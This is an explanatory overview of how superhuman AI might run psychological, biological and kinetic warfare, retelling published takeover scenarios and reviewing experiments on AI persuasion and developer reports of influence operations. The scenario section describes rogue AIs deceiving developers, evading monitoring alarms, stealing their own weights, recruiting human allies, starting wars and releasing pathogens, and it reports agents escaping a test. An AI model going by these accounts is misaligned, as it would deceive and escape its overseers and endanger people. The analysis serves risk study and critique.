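# Warfare run by superhuman AI: psychological, biological and kinetic campaigns, and how plausible analysts find them

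## What is a war run by machines, and who would be running it?

A war run by machines is a conflict in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems plan the attacks and direct most of their execution, work that officers and officials do today. In the most demanding version, the systems outperform the best human experts and combine attacks on people's beliefs with the use of disease and physical force. No such war has taken place, but some weapons already pick their own targets, and some software drafts options for commanders.

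Researchers study the possibility through threat models, which are structured accounts of who could attack, by what means, against what, to what end, and what would have to be true for the attack to succeed. Most of the disagreement is about those conditions for success. It is much harder to judge whether they hold than to name an actor (a government, a sect, a piece of software) and a target (an army, a city, everyone).

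A campaign is a series of operations planned together to reach one strategic aim. A psychological campaign is an organised effort to change what people believe, feel or do in order to gain an advantage in a conflict. A biological campaign is the deliberate use of disease as a weapon, and a kinetic campaign is the use of physical force, such as missiles, drones or robots. These categories are not always easy to separate. The US Department of Defense counts a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose its own targets and "engage" them without further input from a human operator. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that a chatbot built to find foreign citizens online and send them tailored messages could fit that definition as well as an armed drone does. They find it unhelpful to group the two together, and they are probably right when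 it comes to drafting a treaty.

### From robot stories to military risk

The idea of machines fighting people predates AI. Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", features manufactured workers who revolt, and *The Terminator* (1984) gave film audiences a lasting picture of a hostile machine. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more careful case in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that a superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks, might seek control over the world without hating people. Control would merely be a means to its goal, whatever that was, because it brings resources and keeps others from interfering.

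Armed forces have funded AI for decades. In the 1980s the United States ran a ten-year, $1 billion programme that aimed for full machine intelligence and failed to achieve it. The Pentagon's research agency later claimed that a logistics planning tool used in the first Gulf War had alone repaid thirty years of investment in AI. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke recount this history in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (2023), and observe that researchers studying global catastrophe had mostly overlooked it and focused on hypothetical future systems from civilian laboratories. They thought autonomous weapons were unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near term, given their cost and how many can be manufactured, and worried more about AI in and around nuclear forces.

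A central theme of *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) was that AI could threaten humanity's existence without being superintelligent or even reaching human level. Several authors have since written stories about such catastrophes. By September 2026, company heads and politicians were publicly disputing whether developers should slow down.

### Advising, acting and planning

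Autonomy in weapons is not new either. Lundgren and Wood note that landmines and missile interceptors meet the Pentagon's definition, and homing torpedoes steered themselves by sound in the Second World War. But none of these weapons runs a war. The new element would be autonomy at a higher level, in what soldiers call command and control. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) define command as setting the intent and the starting conditions, and control as modifying those conditions as the situation changes.

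Take an invented operation. A navy must reopen a port that an enemy has closed with mines and patrol boats.

- An AI that advises reads the radar and satellite data, estimates where the mines lie and ranks three approaches. The admiral picks one and her staff write the orders.
- An AI that acts under supervision starts from the admiral's decision: clear the northern channel in six days, fire on nothing ashore. It steers the minesweeping drones, reroutes supply ships and jams the patrol boats' radios, while officers watch and can stop any of it. Command stays with the admiral, but much of the control has passed to the machine.
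- An AI that sets the plan receives only the government's wish that the blockade should end. Its calculations may favour leaving the mines where they are and putting the effort into messages to the enemy's public and strikes on the enemy's fuel supply, in a mix that changes by the hour. People may still be able to switch it off, but they no longer decide what the war consists of.

The systems that governments were announcing or considering in 2026 were near the advising end. In June the Pentagon launched "Agent Network", whose AI agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options, as Richard and colleagues report. (An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as code, accounts or machines.) *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written for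 Brazil's armed forces, would give agents the most freedom with logistics and maintenance records and limit them to alerts and suggestions in tasks close to weapons.

An adviser can move along this scale without anyone deciding that it should. In one of Richard and colleagues' invented scenarios, a planning assistant hands the modelling of strikes and supplies to subordinate agents, then reorders its own priorities as the enemy moves, without waiting for direction. They argue that even choosing which sources to consult gives a system a share in the decision, because it determines what the commander will know. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) similarly argues that a person can remain nominally "in the loop" while an outside supplier in effect determines the available options. The same is true if the options come from a machine, so a human signature on the final order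 is weak evidence about who is running the operation.

### What "superhuman" covers, and where systems stood in 2026

An AI is superhuman at a task if it outperforms the best human experts at it. Chess programs have been superhuman for two decades, but they can only play chess. A war involves a long series of different tasks, and superhuman skill at one does not carry over to the next.

Suppose a campaign has a hundred steps, all of which must succeed, and an AI system gets each one right 99 per cent of the time. If failures are independent, the whole campaign succeeds about 37 per cent of the time. In real agents, the steps affect one another. Richard and colleagues stress that each output becomes the next input, so variation builds up along the chain. The success rate will be higher than 37 per cent if the agent catches its own mistakes and lower if it builds on them.

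A system can do great harm without being superhuman at everything. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that people can lose varying degrees of control through the behaviour of AI far less capable than a superintelligence.

Some of the most telling evidence on AI agents' skill and autonomy in 2026 came from tests that went wrong. In the summer, during a test by the AI developer OpenAI, agents found an unplanned way to communicate with one another, reached the internet and spent days hacking into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Breaking into one company's systems is still a long way from waging a campaign. OpenAI and a rival developer, Anthropic, disclosed failures in their evaluation programmes in July. Richard and colleagues treat these incidents as symptoms of a wider problem, that testing remains largely ad hoc.

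*Defining AI Agents* (September 2026) compares published autonomy scales, one of which has at its top an AI that performs all tasks without oversight or control. The paper states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, but it takes this from work published in 2025, so it may be slightly out of date. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented military testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, such as the assumption that a system will behave next month as it did on the day of the test. They concluded that AI agents weaken all eight. They reasoned from public, mostly Western documents and ran no experiments. If they are right, an army could put an agent through every required test and still know little about how it would behave in the field.

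### Three routes to such a war

*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) bases its framework on the distinction between what a system can do and what its owners let it do. A war run by machines always requires a system capable of running it. A government or a few individuals could give the system permission, or it could act without any.

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, classify AI-driven extinction in a similar way, by whether a state, an institution, an individual or the AI itself intended the killing. Their remaining category, deaths that nobody intended, falls outside war. Three routes are enough for judging the conditions of success.

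On the state-run route, a government gives AI systems the conduct of a war. It already has the army, the satellites and the legal authority. It also needs leaders willing to give up command, and AI reliable enough that handing over command works better than keeping a human staff. The power, chips, factories, machines and maintenance that keep an AI-run force operating must survive enemy fire. The AI can be perfectly obedient. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* gives as a leading example an aligned AI, one that does what its operators intend, used in a war destructive enough to threaten extinction.

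On the small-group route, a few people use AI to wage a campaign that once needed a state. This route depends on uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with AI than with other available tools such as web search. The AI has to replace experts and labour that the group lacks. The group has to get past the developer's safeguards or obtain a model without them, and stay hidden while it prepares. It has no army, so it also needs a weapon whose effects spread far beyond anything its members could deliver by hand. That is roughly why Martin singles out biological weapons and cyberattacks as the near-term concerns, although he says his ratings rest on intuition. A large company with its own robots and laboratories would face conditions closer to a state's.

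In the rogue route, a rogue AI wages the campaign for its own ends. A rogue AI is a system that acts against the wishes of its developers and operators and that they cannot readily stop. It has to keep running after people notice it and obtain computers, money, and people or machines to do physical work. To leave humanity dead or powerless, it also needs a physical base that works without human help. This is the only route that requires an AI with hostile aims of its own, meaning aims that involve attacking people.

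A well-known objection applies only to this route. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in 2018 that natural selection gave humans their drive for dominance, and that a superintelligent AI would not necessarily share it. Bostrom's reasoning partly answers this, since control is useful for almost any goal, with or without such a drive. Even if Pinker is right, the other two routes would remain, because governments and small groups would still have hostile aims.

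One route can also lead to another. Richard and colleagues list a tendency to adjust priorities as circumstances change as one property of AI agents, and say the new goals may diverge from the assigned ones. A war started by a government could therefore end up being run by AI agents that no longer follow anyone's instructions.

### Three outcomes that differ in kind

Public debate often fails to distinguish between mass casualties, disempowerment and extinction. Mass casualties are the most familiar of the three. Maas and colleagues define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least one million people across several regions, within minutes to several years. An older definition by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković was looser, in that ten million deaths would qualify but ten thousand might not.

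An attack that killed one million people, about one in eight thousand, would be a historic disaster, but it would leave more than 99.9 per cent of humanity alive, warned and able to respond. To cause extinction, an attacker would have to reach the rest as well, including people on remote islands and people in hiding. Evidence that AI could help a small group start a deadly epidemic is therefore directly relevant to the risk of mass casualties but tells us very little about the risk of extinction. The word "omnicide" in Critch and Tsimerman's title blurs this distinction because it covers the killing of all or almost all humans, and the species may recover if "almost all" leaves viable communities behind.

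Disempowerment is a lasting loss of humanity's ability to decide its own future, whether or not people survive. It need not involve many deaths. Chin and colleagues summarise three forms that the philosopher Adam Bales has described, in which AI systems might actively exercise power over people, undermine people's power to get what they want, or play the key role in determining humanity's future. People could also use an obedient AI to disempower others. Martin describes an existential catastrophe in which a regime of a few humans uses AI to impose its values on the rest of humanity, with no possibility of resistance or change.

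Disempowerment is hard to find evidence for because, by definition, it has to be lasting. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can lose some control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it, and they can lose control at one level while keeping it at another. The Hugging Face break-in was a loss of control over particular agents for a few days. It is evidence that developers' barriers can fail, but it doesn't show whether any system could hold power for years against determined opposition. A low estimate of the risk of extinction doesn't mean that disempowerment is unlikely, since an AI or a regime that ruled through persuasion and dependence would have little reason to kill the people it ruled.

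## How do published scenarios say such a war would unfold?

Four widely read accounts of an AI defeating humanity appeared between 2022 and 2025, and in all of them the AI goes rogue. In each, the AI's first problem is that it runs on computers that other people own and can switch off. The accounts differ mainly in the order in which the AI gains secure computers, helpers, weapons and independence from human labour.

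### Defeat by numbers

The scenario that assumes the least about AI's abilities comes from *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. He leaves aside whether AI systems would want to attack people and asks what would happen if they did. By defeat, he means that people could all be "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained". Earlier writers, including Bostrom, had imagined an attacker far better than any human at inventing things and manipulating people. Karnofsky thinks human-level systems would be enough if there were very many of them.

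Karnofsky's argument depends on how much more computing it takes to train a model than to run it. Adapting figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he supposes that around 2036 a developer uses 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to train the first AI able to do any job a person can do remotely, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or roughly 300 million years, which is equivalent to running several hundred million copies for a year. That is more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, reserves included, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. If each copy needed ten times as much computing, there would be about 30 million. But Karnofsky treats his estimate as a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware.

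In one scenario, companies give AI systems access to the whole economy by installing them wherever it is profitable, perhaps including in robots and military drones. The systems mostly behave well while their numbers grow. They still lack an "AI headquarters", a place with servers and factories that the authorities cannot easily shut down. The AIs could use lies, threats or sincere promises of good treatment later to win over human allies, who could then rent such a place in their own names. The AIs might also deceive the company whose servers they run on, or bargain with a government for protection.

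In Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs' headquarters might mass-produce military equipment, take over other people's computers, develop biological weapons, or do all of these, in no specified order. It needs human allies less as it builds more factories and robots. Once it can attack, AI systems elsewhere join in, and people who shut those systems down lose the use of their own machines. Karnofsky thinks building only a few AIs would not remove the danger, because one escaped system could rent computers through a handful of allies and copy itself.

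One objection is that if many companies and governments have AI, their systems will keep one another in check. Karnofsky replies that this won't help if the AIs side with each other against their owners. That is true, but it restates his premise. He addresses how copies working for rival firms would come to share a plan only in a footnote, where he suggests that they could, for example, email one another.

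### Power by permission

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar course of events, with names and dates. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and DeepCent, a Chinese rival about two months behind. The scenario has two endings, "race" and "slowdown", and only the race ending leads to extinction.

In September 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-4, an AI better at AI research than any human. It runs as 300,000 copies, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. Training rewarded it for succeeding at tasks and seeming honest, and it ended up with the goals of continuing its research, gaining influence and avoiding shutdown. Staff notice signs that it is sabotaging safety work, and a whistleblower leaks their memo to the press. A committee of company and government representatives then votes 6–4 to keep using it, because it fears losing the lead to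 China. Agent-4 already handles OpenBrain's cybersecurity, and its main task is to design its own successor, so it can act without breaking out. It builds that successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests.

By December the most powerful people in Congress, the cabinet and the armed forces are consulting Agent-5 directly, many of them for hours a day. It gives excellent advice, trades favours, and supplies arguments for what many officials already want to believe. AI 2027 does not portray Agent-5 as able to talk anyone into anything, and says the plot would still make sense if it were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. The scenario dates humanity's last plausible chance of keeping control to December, two and a half years before the attack.

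In 2028 Agent-5 and DeepCent's AI, which also has goals its makers never intended, secretly agree to support each other against humans. Each tells its own country's military that the other side is building terrifying weapons. The generals respond by taking humans out of the loop and speeding up production. Well-paid workers build factories in special economic zones, following instructions the AI sends to their phones and glasses, and by the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. The arms race ends in 2029 with a treaty that replaces both AIs with a jointly designed successor. The treaty is really a bargain between the two AIs, though the public takes it for a diplomatic triumph. By then the robots could overpower everyone, and only a few niche industries still have anything to sell them.

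The two armies never fight the war they had prepared for. In mid-2030, the successor AI decides the remaining people are in its way. It releases a dozen biological weapons, which spread unnoticed until it triggers them. Drones then hunt down the few survivors.

### Disease while the AI still needs workers

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute place the epidemic much earlier in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In the story as SuperSummary's study guide retells it, a company named Galvanic runs its new AI, Sable, overnight on 200,000 graphics processors, the chips used for AI, to work on hard mathematical problems. AI in Context, a video team that adapted the story, quotes the book's estimate that a person would need fourteen thousand years to think as many thoughts. During the night Sable's reasoning changes so much that alarms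 designed for earlier patterns of thought no longer go off. Sable also plants ideas in its mathematical work that the next round of training will strengthen, so that later copies share its plan.

Galvanic then sells Sable to large companies. The copies there coordinate, steal the file containing the trained model, and use some mixture of theft, fraud and blackmail to set up an unmonitored copy on 2,000 processors. They also tamper with a smaller model that Galvanic is about to release, which puts Sable in touch with the general public. Sable befriends isolated people, takes remote jobs under false identities, supplies tools to criminals and looks for ways into biological laboratories through their staff.

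About five months into this expansion, Sable worries most about competing AIs, some of them in military laboratories it cannot reach. It wants to weaken human control while preserving the power stations and factories it still depends on. It chooses a contagious virus that causes cancer about a month after a mild illness, and people suspect a human researcher. Sable's public model can work out a treatment for each patient, so the world devotes every available processor to running it. A tenth of humanity dies within six months. The cancers later return, and humanoid robots take over the jobs of those who died.

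Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable finally understands its own workings well enough to improve itself without changing its goals. It becomes a superintelligence and in about a week develops molecular factories, which soon lead to machines that copy themselves. It then no longer needs people. It probably kills them on purpose, though they might instead die as a side effect when heat from its power plants boils the oceans.

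*How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* (2025), a story by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer, describes a campaign that opens with a war between states. The AI, U3, secretly takes over the data centres of its developer, OpenEye, and falsifies the experiments that might have exposed it. It lets spies steal a copy, and soon it is running on Israeli, Chinese and Russian computers and has reached the open internet, where it earns money from jobs, trading and scams. It sets up biotechnology companies with real boards and employees, who think they are looking for a cure for Alzheimer's disease but are helping it develop pathogens.

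U3 expects to beat the world's armies but would rather they weakened each other first. It plants false intelligence that convinces Washington that China will invade Taiwan and convinces Beijing that the United States will strike first, then starts the fighting with a forged order to an American warship. Within two weeks both countries have used up most of their conventional long-range missiles, but the nuclear war U3 had hoped for does not happen.

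The pandemic follows. U3 offers vaccines and resistant crops to governments that surrender, and Russia accepts. The United States and China fire nuclear missiles at Russian cities and the last of their long-range weapons at U3's hidden bases, but many of the bases are decoys. Meanwhile, criminals and cult members whom U3 has protected from the disease build equipment for U3. By January 2027 only 3 per cent of humanity, about 240 million people, is alive. Robots outnumber human workers in 2031, and U3 no longer needs its allies. It keeps the survivors comfortable under glass domes, so the story ends with humanity disempowered after mass casualties, but not extinct.

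### Comparing the accounts

| Account | Route | Persuasion | Disease | Machines | Assumed pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Rogue, by many human-level AIs acting together | Recruits allies who provide property and cover | One possible weapon among several | Robots and military equipment, built or taken over | Human-level AI around 2036; no timetable after that |
| *AI 2027* | Rogue, after two governments hand over their arms build-up | Wins officials' trust and, with it, power | Final attack, once control is secure | A robot economy replaces human labour; drones kill survivors | Just under three years from Agent-4 to extinction |
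| Yudkowsky and Soares | Rogue, by one leading AI | Gains money, helpers and access to laboratories | Weakens humanity and makes it depend on the AI's cures | Humanoid robots replace the dead; molecular machines follow | Three years to superintelligence, then about a week to molecular factories |
| Clymer | Rogue, through a war that the AI provokes between states | Starts the war with forgeries; recruits workers with promises of safety | Main weapon, after the missiles run low | Scarce at first; drones and armed robots win the later fighting | Under a year to near-total loss of life; about five to independence |

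In every account, the AI's intentions stay hidden, or at least deniable, until resistance is hopeless. Discovery alone is not enough to stop the AI. OpenBrain's staff catch Agent-4, and in Clymer's story rival AIs denounce U3, but officials who are racing China discount both warnings.

The accounts also assume that AI systems cooperate or meet no serious rival. Karnofsky assumes cooperation as part of his premise, and in *AI 2027* two AIs with different goals strike a deal. Sable sabotages its competitors, while U3 replaces some rivals with imitations and leaves the well-defended ones alone. In their online note *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they expect a sharp gap between today's AI and systems able to develop their own technologies, and that a story with one such AI was easier to write.

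Perhaps the most questionable assumption is that superior planning soon turns into physical strength. *AI 2027* spends only a couple of sentences on the extermination itself, and its scenario depends far more on robot output reaching a million a month in 2028. It supports this by analogy with the Second World War, when countries converted car factories to make tanks and aircraft, and with a modern car factory, which produces roughly its own weight in cars in under a year. It concedes that all of this is hard to predict.

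Yudkowsky and Soares explain least about Sable's last advance, in which it goes from understanding itself to molecular engineering in about a week. In a note on the ending, they call the specific technologies speculative and a best guess at what physics allows.

The weak point of Clymer's scenario is the rebuilding. In the summer of 2026, his world has about 8,000 robots, or one for every million people. U3 has stockpiled chips, batteries and machine tools, but its recruits must still restart industry on a poisoned planet while under missile attack. One reader commented under the story that 3 per cent of humanity could not maintain the industry the AI needs, so the AI would soon stop working. Clymer gives no adequate answer to this objection in the story.

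The broad agreement among these accounts is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the writers drew on others' ideas. Clymer thanks Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, two of the people behind *AI 2027*, for conversations that inspired his story, and Karnofsky openly builds on Bostrom.

### The wars that people would start

None of the four accounts follows an obedient AI through to catastrophe. Critch and Tsimerman's taxonomy sorts scenarios by who intended the killing. It puts each scenario in the first category that fits, starting with deaths nobody intended and ending with deaths the AI intended. The four accounts belong in the last category, except possibly the one about Sable. If Sable's power plants boil the oceans and it never meant to kill the people still alive, their extinction arguably counts as unintentional.

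Critch and Tsimerman wrote a short story for each category. In the story about states, countries that trade less with one another come to see their neighbours as expendable. They defend their borders with millions of drones, and leaders who want to look tough program "red lines" into the fleets. One violation sets off an automatic response that crosses another line, and the fighting spreads until almost everyone is dead. The drones work as programmed throughout. Governments also arm or fight in *AI 2027* and Clymer's story, but in both an AI has deceived them.

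In one published scenario about institutions, robotics companies with self-sufficient mines, factories and robot fleets are in open conflict with governments. These companies have the physical resources of a state but lack its legal authority to wage war. One of them releases lethal pathogens and withholds a vaccine as a bargaining chip, but the negotiations fail.

The scenarios give very little detail about how a small group would carry out an attack, less than for any other route. In the story about individuals, people who want humanity dead rehearse with their AI systems in simulated worlds until they have a plan that works, but the story doesn't describe the plan. In *AI 2027*, outside testers find that one of OpenBrain's models could help amateurs design a biological weapon, but the safeguards hold and no attack follows.

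Sorting scenarios by intent is awkward when several parties want to kill. In Clymer's war, American and Chinese leaders mean to destroy each other's forces, and U3 means to destroy both. Even in the taxonomy's own story about a hostile AI, people who accept AI rule fight those who reject it, and much of humanity dies in that war before the machines exterminate the rest.

### What a scenario can establish

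Critch and Tsimerman say they wrote their stories for people who hear that AI might cause extinction and ask "But how?" A scenario can answer that question by showing that a sequence of events is coherent, with each stage supplying what the next one needs. It also exposes gaps that are easy to miss in a general argument. Clymer found it hard to write U3's attack and admits he was tempted to let superintelligence explain everything. Scenarios still have to be checked line by line for coherence. Clymer's has a pandemic that is supposed to start two weeks after the war, but he dates the war to July 2026 and the pandemic to June.

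A scenario cannot show that its events are likely, and each added detail makes the whole story less likely, because the probabilities multiply as they do across the steps of a campaign. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this in their online *Resources for Part II*, where they say their story "isn't a prediction". They argue that the outcome is easier to foresee than the path, because many paths lead to it. They compare this to playing chess against the program Stockfish, where a player cannot predict the program's moves but can be sure of losing.

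The comparison assumes much of what is in dispute. Chess gives both players equal pieces, while in a real conflict people begin with the armies, the power stations and the off switch. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a superintelligence could get around such advantages. In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* they say that if people secured computer networks and DNA-synthesis laboratories, it would find some other channel, perhaps one nobody can anticipate. On this reasoning, flaws in the Sable story don't weaken their conclusion, but the story doesn't support it either. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, includes "Unfalsifiable stories of doom", by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, in its list of critiques.

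Karnofsky calls his appendix on how AIs could avoid shutdown "necessarily speculative". Clymer says his story is his worst nightmare, not a prediction, and that his guesses are "probably wildly off". The dates he gave for the war and the pandemic have since passed, and neither happened.

Only *AI 2027* aims at predictive accuracy, though it calls that task impossible. It draws on comments from more than 100 people and about 25 tabletop exercises (discussion-based games in which participants play decision-makers in an invented crisis). It describes its forecasts beyond 2026 as much less well grounded than the earlier ones, and says the advance from capable research assistant to superintelligence could go about five times slower or faster than depicted. A note added in November 2025 explains that 2027 was the team's single most likely year for human-level general AI at publication, and that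 its median estimates were somewhat later. The vote that separates the scenario's two endings takes place in October 2027.

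## Could AI systems win a conflict by influencing minds?

AIs in published scenarios use persuasion for different purposes. Agent-5 in *AI 2027* wins the confidence of senior officials, U3 in Clymer's story frightens two governments into fighting each other, and Karnofsky's AIs need people willing to rent property for them. A psychological campaign could aim to shift the opinion of a whole population, to deceive or pressure a few important people, or to recruit helpers for physical work. Researchers have measured opinion change in large experiments, but the evidence on deceiving and recruiting individuals comes mostly from cases that AI developers caught on their own services. The developers often cannot tell whether those attempts worked.

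Musulan, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Online Influence Campaigns*, distinguish persuasion, which offers reasons or information, from manipulation, which often involves deception, and coercion, which limits someone's choices with a threat. The experiments mostly test persuasion because ethics boards would not let researchers threaten volunteers, a limit that would not apply to a wartime campaign.

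### Experiments on changing opinions

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in the UK chat with one of 19 language models, covering 707 issues in total. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after chatting for about nine minutes with a model told to argue one side. Models told to rely on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points relative to a control group, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Conversations also moved people 41 to 52 per cent further than a 200-word argument written by the same model.

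A largely overlapping team next tested whether a good human persuader could do just as well. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 participants. In three of them, participants discussed one of ten UK policy questions by text with either a person or a model, without being told which. Most of the human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

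| Human persuaders | Preparation | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary survey workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers from a fundraising firm | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | Chose the issues; about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
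| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours, studying the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

No individual human persuader did better than the average AI once the researchers allowed for chance. Among participants who initially opposed the assigned position, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

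In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after a conversation with an AI or with one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised funds for that charity for years. The AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence, and the canvassers increased it by about 7 pence.

These effects fade. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remained after a month. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the participants in their newer opinion experiments again, five to ten months after the conversations, and 2,782 responded. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. Repeated conversations might sustain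 or increase the effect, but the researchers leave that question to future work.

### Where the advantage comes from

The best-supported explanation for the AI's advantage is that it made more arguments. It wrote replies of 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of such claims accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in persuasiveness. AI is therefore already superhuman at persuading strangers by text, in the narrow sense that it beat the best people tested, but its advantage came from speed rather than a new persuasive technique.

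Many of the claims are false. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of them in 2025 and rated 81 per cent as accurate, but the more persuasive settings produced less accurate claims. A version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 per cent of the time when told to rely on information and 78 per cent of the time under other instructions. Telling a different model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive, which suggests that the errors are a by-product of making so many claims. The 2026 participants were hardly any more likely to feel lied to when more of the claims were inaccurate. A propagandist who doesn't care about the truth would therefore lose little by being careless with facts, at least within one conversation.

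Personal tailoring mattered much less than many people had feared. Giving models information such as a participant's age, party and reasons for an opinion added 0.4 points on average, and no method of tailoring added more than one point. But these experiments tested only political arguments, not how well someone could use knowledge of a target's debts, friends and habits for a forgery or a threat.

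The experiments depended on AI holding many conversations at once, so that ability has already been demonstrated. Persuasion also doesn't require a leading developer's model. In 2025 Hackenburg and colleagues took a small model that anyone can download and added a second model that picked the most promising of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. The result matters for the small-group route because a group running its own model doesn't have to get past a developer's safeguards.

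The 2025 data suggest that more computing in training would make AI only modestly more persuasive, far short of being able to talk anyone into anything. The predicted gain is 1.6 points from ten times as much computing and 3.2 points from a hundred times as much. Changes in training methods could have a larger effect, since two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points. These figures are weak evidence about a superintelligence, which might find methods that no current system uses.

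### Ten points among one person in twenty

Suppose 5 per cent of a country's adults are willing to have a full conversation with a persuasive AI, which moves them by 10 points on average. The average across all adults then moves by 0.05 × 10, or half a point.

Half a point matters when a decision is close. If a referendum on a peace treaty stood at 50.4 per cent in favour and 49.6 per cent against, a half-point shift from Yes to No would defeat the treaty. That shift is 300,000 people, assuming the 10-point effect means that 10 in every 100 people who engage change sides. (This is generous, because the experiments measured agreement on a scale.) But if 80 per cent of the country wanted to resist an invader, 79.5 per cent still would afterwards, and a government that doesn't have to ask the public might not notice any change. Timing also matters, because if the effect faded as it did in the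 2026 follow-up, less than a tenth of a point would remain after ten months.

Three million conversations at 14 minutes each, the typical length in the 2026 opinion experiments, would take 700,000 hours, or about 400 people working full-time for a year. A government could employ that many people. AI makes mass persuasion cheaper and somewhat more effective for a state, but a small group or a rogue AI could not do it at all without AI labour. Whoever runs the campaign, the people it targets must still give 700,000 hours of their own time to the conversations. Moving the country by five points would take conversations with half of all adults.

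### Swarms and false consensus

One way around the shortage of attention is to make people believe that everyone around them already agrees. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes groups of AI agents that keep the same identities over time, remember past exchanges, coordinate towards shared goals and adapt to reactions with little human supervision. A single operator could run thousands of personas that post in different styles and at different hours, so that software looking for copied messages misses them. People judge what is normal partly by what their peers seem to think. If a hundred apparent neighbours voice the same doubt, a reader takes it as a hundred independent opinions, even though one operator controls them all.

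The article's authors, who include Bostrom and several misinformation researchers, call these harms conditional. They cite the human-operated Twitter campaign that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran in 2016. One per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think AI removes the limits of cost and speed that held such operations back. They may be right, but posting more does not by itself get the other 99 per cent of users to read the posts.

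Research on swarms has so far relied heavily on simulation. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025), simulated propagandists coordinated almost as well without communicating as when they shared and voted on strategies. The simulation had only 50 agents and no human participants, so it shows that AI agents can coordinate, but not whether people would believe them. *IO Factory* (2026) provides a simulated environment where researchers can vary a whole campaign, and acknowledges that synthetic populations have limits. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which focuses on Africa, describes a plausible scenario in which swarms win credibility inside online communities. All this work still assumes, rather than measures, the effect of a large swarm on real opinion.

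The idea that AI agents could build trust over time also rests mostly on assumption. Schroeder and colleagues expect agents to spend long periods inside a community and gradually shift its language and norms. This is worth taking seriously because messages from people we know can be unusually effective, as Hackenburg and colleagues note. But they raise the point as a limitation, since their AI was more persuasive than strangers and might not be more persuasive than a friend.

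### What developers have caught

Real operations have used AI in more ordinary ways. Developers often rate them on the Breakout Scale, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* describes as a six-level measure of an operation's reach. In Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), an operator in Kenya had the company's model, Claude, write political tweets in batches of 50. This operation was in Category One because the posts never got beyond a closed circle of accounts on one platform. A commercial service aimed at Malaysian voters ran about a thousand fake accounts and a fake news site, and reached Category Two. One person in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to produce at least 1,500 false headlines. That operation was in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms.

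Anthropic also removed three Iranian accounts whose users were planning "cognitive warfare", their term for a non-military effort to shape opinion at home and abroad. All three had links to state propaganda institutions. The users relied on Claude more for administration than for persuasion. They had it write doctrine manuals, plan campaigns and invent personas, work that would otherwise have needed a fully staffed office.

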